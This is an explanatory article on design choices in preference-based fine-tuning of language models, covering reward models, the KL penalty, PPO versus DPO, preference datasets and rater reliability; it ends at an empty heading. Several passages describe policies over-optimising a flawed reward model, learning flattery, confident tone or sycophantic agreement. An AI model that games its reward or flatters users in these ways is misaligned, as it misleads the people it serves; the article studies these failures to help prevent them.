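# Design choices in preference-based fine-tuning beyond the policy-gradient algorithm

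## The training pipeline and its decisions

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model using judgements about which of several answers is better. It comes late in training, after pretraining has taught the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, stay truthful and decline harmful requests. Few of these qualities reduce to a rule that a program could check, and writing ideal answers by hand as demonstrations is slow and expensive. Comparing two finished answers is often much easier, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives this as one reason for adding comparisons to demonstrations.

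The best-known version of preference-based fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to summarising text. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train models to follow a broad range of instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reported that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That model family, InstructGPT, has been superseded, but its three training steps are still the easiest introduction to the subject. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey, treats them as the foundation to which later recipes added stages and data.

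### One prompt through the pipeline

Consider a prompt that Ouyang and colleagues invented to resemble their customers' requests: "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career."

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers. About 40 contractors wrote answers to prompts of this kind, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them on about 13,000 prompts. From this step on, the literature calls the model a policy. For a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Sampling from it twice usually gives two different lists of five ideas.

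The SFT model then generates several such lists and a labeller ranks them. InstructGPT's labellers saw between four and nine answers at a time. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which consist of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. OpenAI trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. It started as an SFT model that had a single numerical output instead of the layer that produces token probabilities, and training adjusted its scores until the preferred answer in a pair tended to score higher.

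The last step needs no labels. The policy samples an answer, called a rollout, to a new prompt, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI did this with about 31,000 prompts. Without a constraint, the policy tends to learn answers that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, a problem called over-optimisation. To limit this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score for departing from a reference policy, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, multiplied by a coefficient called beta.

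The cycle can repeat, with a new reward model trained on new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. However, most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of answers from its SFT models.

Recipes have since grown. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs. It finished with a short run on some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right. DeepSeek R1's training used large-scale reinforcement learning on checks of that kind and added preference reward models only in a final, mixed stage. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training around ten specialist models and merging their skills into one. Verifiable and learned rewards use the same loop of sampling, scoring and updating, but they fail differently, and a finding from automatically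 checked answers may not hold for a learned reward.

### From comparisons to a score

Labellers often disagree. Those who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. It makes sense, then, to treat a label as a draw from a probability, and the usual assumption about that probability is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score and sets the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

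$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The difference in reward is the log odds of the preference. For a sense of scale, suppose that every pair had the same gap and that labellers judged independently. Agreement of 72.6% would then mean that each labeller picks the favoured answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.6.

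The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to the career prompt would not change any predicted preference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that it would not change the best policy under the KL penalty either. Comparing answers to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether a 4 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another. OpenAI set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

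The formula also assumes that all labellers share one scale of quality. But labellers differ in expertise, attention and values. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring these differences can bias the scores and produce a policy that suits the intended users poorly.

### The objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, training tries to maximise expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence:

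$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The full objective averages this over the training prompts. Because the divergence averages over the policy's own answers, it is called the reverse KL. It heavily penalises a policy for favouring an answer that the reference would almost never give, and penalises it comparatively little for dropping one that the reference gives often. SFT amounts to minimising the forward KL, which averages over the training data and penalises the model for leaving any of it uncovered. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety where the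 policy might otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The best policy has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Put both terms under one average:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because over all answers it sums to some number $Z(x)$ that need not be 1. Dividing by that number gives a proper distribution,

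$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the maximum lies at $\pi = \pi^*$. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, from a 2026 course that goes with the textbook, calls this optimum the "reward-tilted reference": take each answer's reference probability, multiply it by exp(reward/beta), and rescale so that everything sums to one.

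Suppose the career prompt had only three possible answers.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Multiplier, beta 1 | Optimum, beta 1 | Multiplier, beta 0.5 | Optimum, beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.29 | 7.39 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 | 54.6 | 0.80 |

With beta at 1, the products of probability and multiplier are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the optimal probabilities. Average reward rises from 0.70 under the reference to 1.35, at a KL divergence of 0.32. Halving beta raises the average reward to 1.76 but nearly triples the divergence, to 0.92. A very large beta would keep the optimum close to the reference, and as beta approaches zero all the probability goes to C.

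Reward and beta enter the formula only as a ratio. Doubling every reward score therefore has exactly the same effect as halving beta, so a value of beta that suits one reward model may be far too high or too low for another. An answer that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

If C is a list of flattering platitudes with a true value of 0, but the reward model wrongly scores it at 2, the average score rises just as before, from 0.70 to 1.35 to 1.76. Average true quality falls from 0.30 to 0.29 with beta at 1, and to 0.16 with beta at 0.5. This is a small example of over-optimisation, which cannot be detected from the score alone.

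Many recipes built on verifiable rewards omit the KL penalty to a reference model. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3, both from 2026, among the models trained without it, and links the trend to verifiable rewards being much less prone to over-optimisation. When a learned model supplies the score, a mistake like the one about C is still possible, so the case for dropping the penalty is weaker.

### Policy gradients and DPO

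Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible text. A policy-gradient method approaches it by trial. It samples an answer and works out the return, which is the total reward credited to that answer after penalties, discounts and rescaling. It then subtracts a baseline, the return it expected for that prompt, and what remains is the advantage. The update to the weights $\theta$ is proportional to

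$$A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

so a positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less so. In the example, a policy that starts at the reference expects a reward of 0.7, and sampling A, B or C gives an advantage of −0.7, +0.3 or +1.3. The baseline leaves the average update unchanged and makes it less noisy. PPO takes several steps on each batch of rollouts and limits the gain from moving an answer's probability far from its value at sampling time; it gets its baseline from an additional network, the value model. Other policy-gradient methods, as Lambert explains, compute the baseline from other answers to the same prompt. All of them depend on data that is on-policy, meaning sampled from the current policy, or close to it. Data from an older or different model is off-policy.

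Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the optimum gives the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z$ terms cancel. The chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

$$\sigma\big(h(y_1) - h(y_2)\big), \qquad \text{where } h(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

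This holds for the three answers. With beta at 1, the log ratios for C and A are 0.97 and −1.03, which differ by 2, exactly their gap in reward. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and fits it to a fixed set of preference pairs as one would fit a classifier, without sampling during training. But because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, the preferred answer can itself become less probable if the other's probability falls faster, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 6*. The pairs may also come from older or different models, which is one suspected reason why DPO tends to reach a lower peak performance than methods that sample as they train.

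### What remains to decide

Lambert considers the choice among DPO's many variants far less important than the starting model and the data. A team that has chosen a policy-gradient algorithm also still has to make most of its decisions, in roughly the following order.

1. Who judges, and by what instructions. OpenAI put helpfulness first in training, although its final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Instructions like these move the line between complying and refusing. A judge model, meaning a language model that rates or compares answers, brings tastes of its own: Lambert notes that GPT-4 favours long answers and answers that resemble its own.

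2. Which prompts and answers to compare. This determines the skills that training reaches and the differences it amplifies. Tülu 3 included answers from the model in training. Olmo 3, a year later, paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter model with answers from one of 0.6 billion, on the theory that the contrast matters more than the source.

3. How to build the reward model, and how to test it before training against it. Any habit that it overrates, such as flattery or padding, can become a habit of the policy. Bigger is not automatically safer here: OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for its largest policy, partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

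4. How to combine several signals. Helpfulness, safety and automatic checks can pull against one another, and their weights decide what the model gives up. InstructGPT's training also mixed in updates on pretraining text, which greatly reduced its losses on public language benchmarks with little change in labellers' preferences.

5. Which reference policy to use, and how large to make beta. Together they govern how far style and content can move and how much variety survives.

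6. How to organise the rollouts: how many answers per prompt, how long, and how old a sample may be when the update uses it. Stale samples can lead to destructively large updates, and a policy that breaks down in training may produce poor text on every kind of prompt.

7. How to turn scores into returns. PPO subtracts the KL penalty token by token, so one odd word can lose credit at the point where it occurs. Methods without a value model usually spread a single number over the whole answer, which reinforces its weak passages along with its good ones.

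8. What to measure, and when to stop. By the usual test, loss on held-out examples, InstructGPT's SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data. OpenAI trained for 16 passes anyway, because longer training improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. A team that trusted the loss would have stopped much earlier, with a model that people liked less.

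## Which decisions change the result most

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the Tülu and Olmo models, ran an early controlled comparison of these decisions. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 after SFT, and changed the preference data, algorithm, reward model and training prompts in turn. The model is long out of date, so its scores matter less now than the differences between them.

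The researchers measured each result on eleven benchmarks, grouped these into six categories (factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following), and averaged the category scores. Tülu 2 13B started with an average of 56.8.

### Four changes to one model

Training the same model with DPO separately on each of 14 preference datasets gave average scores from 51.5 to 61.0. The best result came from UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs for which GPT-4 had rated the answers of 17 models on several aspects. Using GPT-4's single overall rating of the same answers instead gave 60.3. The number of pairs explained little of the variation. HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs gave 58.0, and 500,000 pairs scraped from Stack Exchange gave 57.8.

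The quality of the answers also made little difference. When Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the answers, training on 10,000 pairs from the strongest group gave a score of 57.3, compared with 58.1 for the middle group and 57.5 for the weakest. They concluded that the choice of which answer to prefer mattered more than how good the answers were.

The worst result came from the 2024 release of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare different models' answers. Instruction following improved from 44.2 to 50.7, but safety fell from 91.8 to 58.1 and coding from 45.1 to 37.7. The researchers suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Factuality stayed within a point of its starting value on all 14 datasets.

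On five of the datasets, they also trained a reward model and ran PPO against it. PPO beat DPO on all five, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The PPO models were also much more likely to work through a maths problem step by step, even without worked examples in the prompt, which may explain their higher reasoning scores.

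With PPO and UltraFeedback unchanged, replacing a 13B reward model with a 70B one raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose more, from 53.0 to 58.0. Training the 13B reward model on more varied data did not improve the policy. A mixture of about 260,000 pairs raised that reward model's score on RewardBench, a direct test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained against it averaged 61.6, slightly below the earlier 62.2.

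The last change was to the prompts on which PPO samples its answers. These prompts need no labels, so a team can choose them to target a particular skill. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70B reward model, the best policy reached 62% on the GSM8K test, compared with 46% for the starting model. But policies trained with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's own, perhaps because the reward model scored answers to unfamiliar prompts inaccurately.

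The researchers then tried the same idea to improve general performance, mixing extra maths and coding prompts into the UltraFeedback prompts while keeping the total number fixed. The average score fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. Even GSM8K accuracy fell with the best reward model, from 58.0 to 56.5.

In the best sequence of changes, training with DPO on UltraFeedback gained 4.2 points over the starting model. Switching to PPO added another 1.2 points and using a larger reward model added 0.6, while using mixed prompts lost 0.4. Ivison and colleagues ranked the decisions in that order.

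### The ranking depends on the measure

That ranking describes the overall average. The same experiments give other rankings for reasoning and for safety.

| Change | Overall average | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best of 14 datasets, with DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 | 46.0 to 50.9 | 58.1 to 93.1 |
| DPO to PPO, mean of five datasets | +0.7 | +1.3 | +2.3 |
| 13B to 70B reward model | +0.6 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
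| UltraFeedback prompts to mixed prompts | −0.4 | −0.8 | +0.8 |

For safety, the choice of dataset is almost the only decision that matters. PPO's apparent average gain of 2.3 points over DPO comes from a single dataset, the 2023 release of Chatbot Arena, where safety was 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two algorithms were within a point of each other. PPO seems to have done less damage than DPO when the data were harmful, rather than improving safety in general.

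The two lowest-ranked decisions become important for grade-school maths. The larger reward model raised the GSM8K score by 5 points, and the best score with prompts aimed at the test was another 4 points higher.

The study's design also explains part of preference data's lead. Its row gives the gap between the best and worst of 14 options, while the other rows compare two. UltraFeedback beat the runner-up, a dataset called Nectar, by 1.8 points. Results from UltraFeedback's two kinds of rating differed by 0.7 points, the same as the average gain from PPO. Much of the gap across datasets comes from the safety category. Without it, the gap shrinks from 9.5 points to 5.5, and Chatbot Arena 2024 ends up slightly above the starting model instead of 5 points below it.

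Some benchmarks favour particular changes. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels, and AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test, also relies on a judge model. AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising through three passes over the training prompts. IFEval, which checks precise instructions automatically, peaked after half a pass, and GSM8K peaked after one. A team that tracked only AlpacaEval 2 would have trained too long for the other two.

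### What changing one part at a time can miss

An experiment of this kind changes one design choice at a time and holds the others fixed. There is some evidence that these choices interact, so the measured effect of each may differ when the others are set differently.

Ivison and colleagues repeated the main steps on Llama 3 8B. The SFT model averaged 61.3, DPO raised this to 64.1, and PPO reached 64.9 with an 8B reward model and 65.8 with a 70B one. They write in passing that DPO did better here, but their scores put PPO ahead. Mixed prompts lowered the average by 0.4 points on Llama 2 and by 6.9 on Llama 3, which put the Llama 3 policy below the SFT model. Its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. These prompts may suit Llama 3 badly, or the run may have gone wrong. The researchers reused their earlier training settings, and a single run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

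Training settings can change which dataset performs better. For *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2 tried two preference mixes on a 70B model. The first mix scored higher at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ (72.7 to 71.1), but the second scored higher at 2 × 10⁻⁷ (74.4 to 71.2). A team that tested only one of these rates could have picked either mix, depending on the rate.

The remedy is to tune each option separately, with equal effort. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) did this for the preference datasets it trained on, searching over learning rate, beta and dataset size for each. For the Tülu 3 side of the comparison, however, it re-evaluated Ai2's released DPO model instead of training a new one. Ivison and colleagues did this only in part. They used a lower beta with the 70B reward models because those tolerated it better, so their comparison of reward models also varies beta.

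Small differences are also hard to trust. The PPO run on UltraFeedback scores 62.2 in the main comparison but 61.7 in an appendix, with the same set-up. That 0.5-point gap is nearly as large as the gain from using a reward model five times the size.

Finally, the datasets were all public, and the human-labelled ones may poorly represent the data a large company buys. In 2024 the newsletter Interconnects estimated, partly from rumour, that Meta had spent $10–20 million or more on preference data. UltraFeedback's win over public human data does not show how it would compare with purchased data like Meta's.

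### Whether the ranking has held

Later open recipes support ranking preference data as the most influential choice, but not ranking the algorithm second. They offer little evidence on reward models because they have relied mainly on DPO and verifiable rewards.

PPO's advantage over DPO disappeared within months. Starting from an early Tülu 3 checkpoint that scored 55.7, PPO scored 54.5 and 55.5 at two values of beta, and standard DPO scored 55.2. A variant of DPO that divides each answer's log probability by its length scored highest, at 57.3. The same variant scored only 46.8 with a smaller beta and three passes over the data instead of one. Those two settings changed the average by 10.5 points, more than the choice among 14 datasets did in the earlier study, though the benchmarks were different. In a later comparison for *Tulu 3*, PPO again scored slightly below DPO, but the developers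 had not tried to tune PPO's reward model, so it might have done better with more work.

Choosing among reasonable datasets made less difference. Fourteen results from Tülu 3's data-mixing experiments ranged only from 60.5 to 62.3, and replacing the judge model that labelled the pairs changed the average by at most 0.7.

A year later, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, found larger differences when they kept DPO fixed and changed the preference data for a 7B model that began at 51.9.

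| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| Data from the previous generation, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| UltraFeedback-style data with newer models and a newer judge | 55.4 |
| The same, always including answers from weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, also rejecting the worst answer each time | 57.4 |
| Strong model's answer preferred to weak model's, with no judge | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair together | 60.4 |

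Using better models and a better judge had not improved the results. The developers attribute this to nearly all the answers having become good, so that the two answers in a pair differed too little for the model to learn from them. Lowering the quality of the rejected answers fixed this. About two thirds of the final step's 2.8-point gain comes from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

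Another experiment, on the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, more clearly separates the effect of contrast between answers from the effect of their quality. Further SFT on the strong model's answers lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same kind of answers, paired with much worse ones, raised it from 70.3 to 72.9.

Ettinger and colleagues also compared whole stages of training on this version. The SFT model scored 70.1. DPO alone raised this to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. The ranking again depends on the measure. On IFEval, DPO lowered the score by 2 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 5. The reinforcement learning used automatic checks for maths, code and precise instructions, and a judge model for chat, so its gains may not carry over to training with a learned reward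 model.

For reward models, the most direct recent evidence comes from image generation. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), the trained generator's win rate against its starting point rose from 53.7% to 64.2% as the reward model's training data grew from 10,000 human preference pairs to 5.6 million. Quadrupling the data did not help in the Tülu 2 experiment, possibly because the added pairs came from other, often weaker sources and the increase was much smaller. It is still unknown whether language models would benefit from millions of consistent human comparisons.

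A benchmark average can also hide a change in behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined how often Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agrees with users. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage, and reinforcement learning did not reverse the increase. Training only on pairs chosen by a GPT judge produced less sycophancy than training only on pairs of responses from strong and weak models. In Olmo 3's own comparison, those two kinds of data had average scores of 57.4 and 57.6, which gave almost no reason to choose between them.

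### Dividing a fixed budget

For a general-purpose model, these results suggest working on the preference data first and using many short DPO runs to compare datasets. At Tülu 3's scale, a PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines and a DPO run about 4 hours on one. One PPO run therefore used about as much machine time as 14 DPO runs, enough to try four datasets at three settings each and repeat the best combination twice. The best dataset under DPO may well also be the best under PPO, since the five datasets in the 2024 study ranked in the same order under both algorithms.

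Money seems better spent on pairs with a clearer contrast, or from a source that adds something different, than on simply adding more pairs. Some of Olmo 3's scores peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell, although its competition maths scores kept improving for longer.

A 70B reward model is hard to justify for general use, and Ivison and colleagues note that the 13B one does almost as well when compute is short. A team that mainly wants better maths should spend more of its budget on a strong reward model and on prompts close to the target task. If a program can check the answers, a long reinforcement learning run is also an option. Ai2 continued its best 32B run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which comes to about $226,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour it uses in its own estimates. The score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 72.5 to 78.1, while AlpacaEval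 2 fell from 74.2 to 69.1. A run this long would carry a much greater risk of over-optimisation with a learned reward.

A compute budget should include evaluation, which used 10–20% of compute while Ai2 developed the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B. Repeated tests of the same model typically had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 1.5 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, so a one-point lead on either is weak grounds for choosing a dataset. Some of the evaluation compute should go to separate tests of safety and sycophancy, because the choice of data caused harm in both areas that higher scores elsewhere could hide.

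## Asking for and recording judgements

The meaning of a preference label depends on who the rater was, what they were asked and how long they had to answer. Datasets with the same pairwise format can differ in all three.

### Forms of feedback

Most teams ask raters to compare answers and then train on the comparisons. Lambert notes that ratings of single answers more often serve as extra information.

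| Form | What it records | What it loses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | Which of two answers is better | How much better, and why | Low |
| Graded choice | Direction and strength ("much" or "slightly" better) | The reason | Slightly more than a binary choice |
| Absolute rating | A level for each answer | Small differences, which become ties | Five answers need 5 ratings, against 10 comparisons |
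| Per-aspect ratings | Which quality is at fault | How the rater would trade one quality against another | About twice that of an overall score |
| Edit or critique | What a better answer would look like | How other answers compare | Highest, since the rater has to write |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether a user approved | Any comparison, and the views of users who click nothing | Almost none |

Teams often ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response over another, then discard the strength of the preference. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, whose even number of steps rules out ties, but reduced each rating to a binary label for the reward model.

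On an absolute scale, each rater has to decide what a 5 means, and raters may leave much of the scale unused. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) warns that people tend to avoid the ends of such scales. By contrast, in a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trained a model to ask research questions, over 85% of scores on a 1–5 scale were a 1 or a 5.

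Per-aspect forms are meant to record the reason for a choice. A short list of reasons can be enough. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 raters explained their choices between Chatbot Arena answers, and 21 categories covered more than 90% of their reasons. It is harder to get raters to judge each aspect separately. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed raters some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though an answer's factual accuracy does not depend on the prompt. Raters who worked through a checklist of errors also gave those errors more weight in their overall scores.

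An edit carries the most information per item. The corrected answer can serve as an SFT example, and it can also be paired with the original as preference data. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes training on the written critique together with the revision, so that the model learns how one leads to the other. The risk is that the model also learns to follow incorrect critiques.

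### Ratings against rankings

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons yield the same preferences. Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. One group of crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7. Another group compared answers in pairs and could also call them equal. The study turned the ratings into preferences (a 5 beats a 4) and checked them against the comparisons. On 500 pairs, the two methods agreed 40.6% of the time. GPT-3.5 did both tasks on 42,000 pairs, and its ratings and comparisons agreed 42% of the time.

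Three quarters of the human mismatches are mild, in that one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner. The methods picked opposite winners on 14% of all pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where both picked a winner. Different people did the two tasks, so ordinary differences between raters explain part of the gap, but those differences cannot explain GPT-3.5's results.

Seeing two answers together also seems to change how raters judge them. For 58% of 500 pairs, scoring the answers side by side on the 1–7 scale gave a different result from scoring each alone. In one example, raters who compared the answers chose the denser one because the other seemed dull, while raters who saw each answer alone marked the denser one down for its density.

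The format affected later results too. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on GPT-3.5's labels, sampled 64 answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n that doesn't change the policy's weights. People compared the chosen answers with those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model. The win rate was 33.9% without selection, 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people instead rated each answer on its own, the gains were 5.0 points with the ratings-trained model and 4.3 with the comparisons-trained one. So a team that both trains and evaluates on comparisons may overstate its progress.

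Designers must also decide how to handle ties. People called 31% of the pairs equal, but the usual loss can't handle ties, so Bansal and colleagues dropped them before training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead counts each tie in a dataset called MultiPref as half a vote for each side. Without a tie option, an indifferent rater has to guess, and with only one label per pair, nobody can later distinguish that guess from a firm choice.

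### Split votes and mistaken labels

Suppose six of ten raters prefer answer A to answer B. A soft label keeps the split, as a target of 0.6. If $d$ is the gap between the two scores, the reward model's loss is

$$L(d) = -0.6 \log \sigma(d) - 0.4 \log \sigma(-d),$$

and its slope is $\sigma(d) - 0.6$. The slope reaches zero when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, so training settles at a gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$.

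A majority label records only that A won, so a 6–4 vote and a 10–0 vote have the same target. The loss is then $-\log \sigma(d)$, and its slope, $\sigma(d) - 1$, is negative at every finite gap, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until something else stops it, such as the end of the run. Entering the ten votes as ten separate pairs has the same effect as the soft label, so the vote split is lost only when a team takes the majority first. Taking the majority is the more common practice in data labelling, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026).

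Two 2026 studies of text classifiers suggest how much soft labels can help, although neither trained a reward model. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) looked for arguments with an unstated premise. With soft labels, the share of implicit cases that the classifier found rose from 0.608 to 0.706, and these were the cases on which annotators disagreed most. The two classifiers also had different training objectives, which may account for some of the gain. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on sexism in Arabic comments, reports a weaker result. Soft labels had less effect on how closely the predictions matched the annotators overall than on where they matched.

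Other disagreement is plain error. Suppose that careful judgement would favour A 90% of the time, but a random 20% of labels come out reversed. A then appears to win when a correct label favours A or a reversed one should have favoured B:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

The gap in scores falls from $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ to $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$. Random reversals don't change which answer is ahead if they affect fewer than half the labels, but they shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. A true 60% preference appears as 56%, and its gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24. The policy moves less when gaps are smaller, much as it would with a larger beta.

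An error rate of 20% is realistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants rejudged the same pairs after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Raters with fixed preferences who chose the wrong answer by mistake 20% of the time would agree with themselves at that rate, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Choices marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested models only on pairs marked "much better".

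Some pairs are probably more likely to be mislabelled than others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Human Preferences Flip* that long or difficult answers are harder to judge, so their labels are more likely to be reversed. They cite an earlier finding that 10% more reversed labels can cut a model's win rate by 30%. Their version of DPO estimates each pair's risk of reversal from the answers' lengths, the predictability of their text and the gap in implied reward. A pair with an estimated risk of 50% has no influence on training, and a higher risk can reverse the update. This may correct a careless label, but a considered minority opinion could get the same risk estimate.

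### Raters, instructions and time

Teams that buy human labels usually go through a vendor. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The first batches are used partly for calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard more data from them than from later ones.

Buyer and vendor also have to agree on written guidelines. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, so asking them the same question twice will not reveal the misunderstanding. Asking for their reasons might reveal it, and *Bridging the Gap* (2023) recommends collecting a rationale with each ranking.

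A small group of similar raters will agree more often, which makes the labels less noisy. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) argues that reducing noise this way means representing fewer people's values. Giving more weight to raters who agree with the rest further amplifies the majority's views.

Raters' expertise and time matter most when errors are hard to see. Hosking and colleagues told several models to answer assertively or cautiously and hid this instruction from the raters. They then compared the factual errors crowdworkers reported with those found in their own careful checks of 300 answers, excluding refusals.

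| Style requested | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the answers that contained the most errors. Each of the researchers' figures is based on at most about 60 answers, so the rise in true errors is uncertain, but the gap between the two groups in the last row is too wide to be due to chance. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), so a reward model trained on such scores could easily learn to favour a confident tone.

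The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up. But the workers earned £0.60 a pair, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Ordinary attention checks would not have caught the problem, since raters in the study's first experiment scored the planted off-topic answers below the genuine ones more than 97% of the time.

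### Answers that persuade without being right

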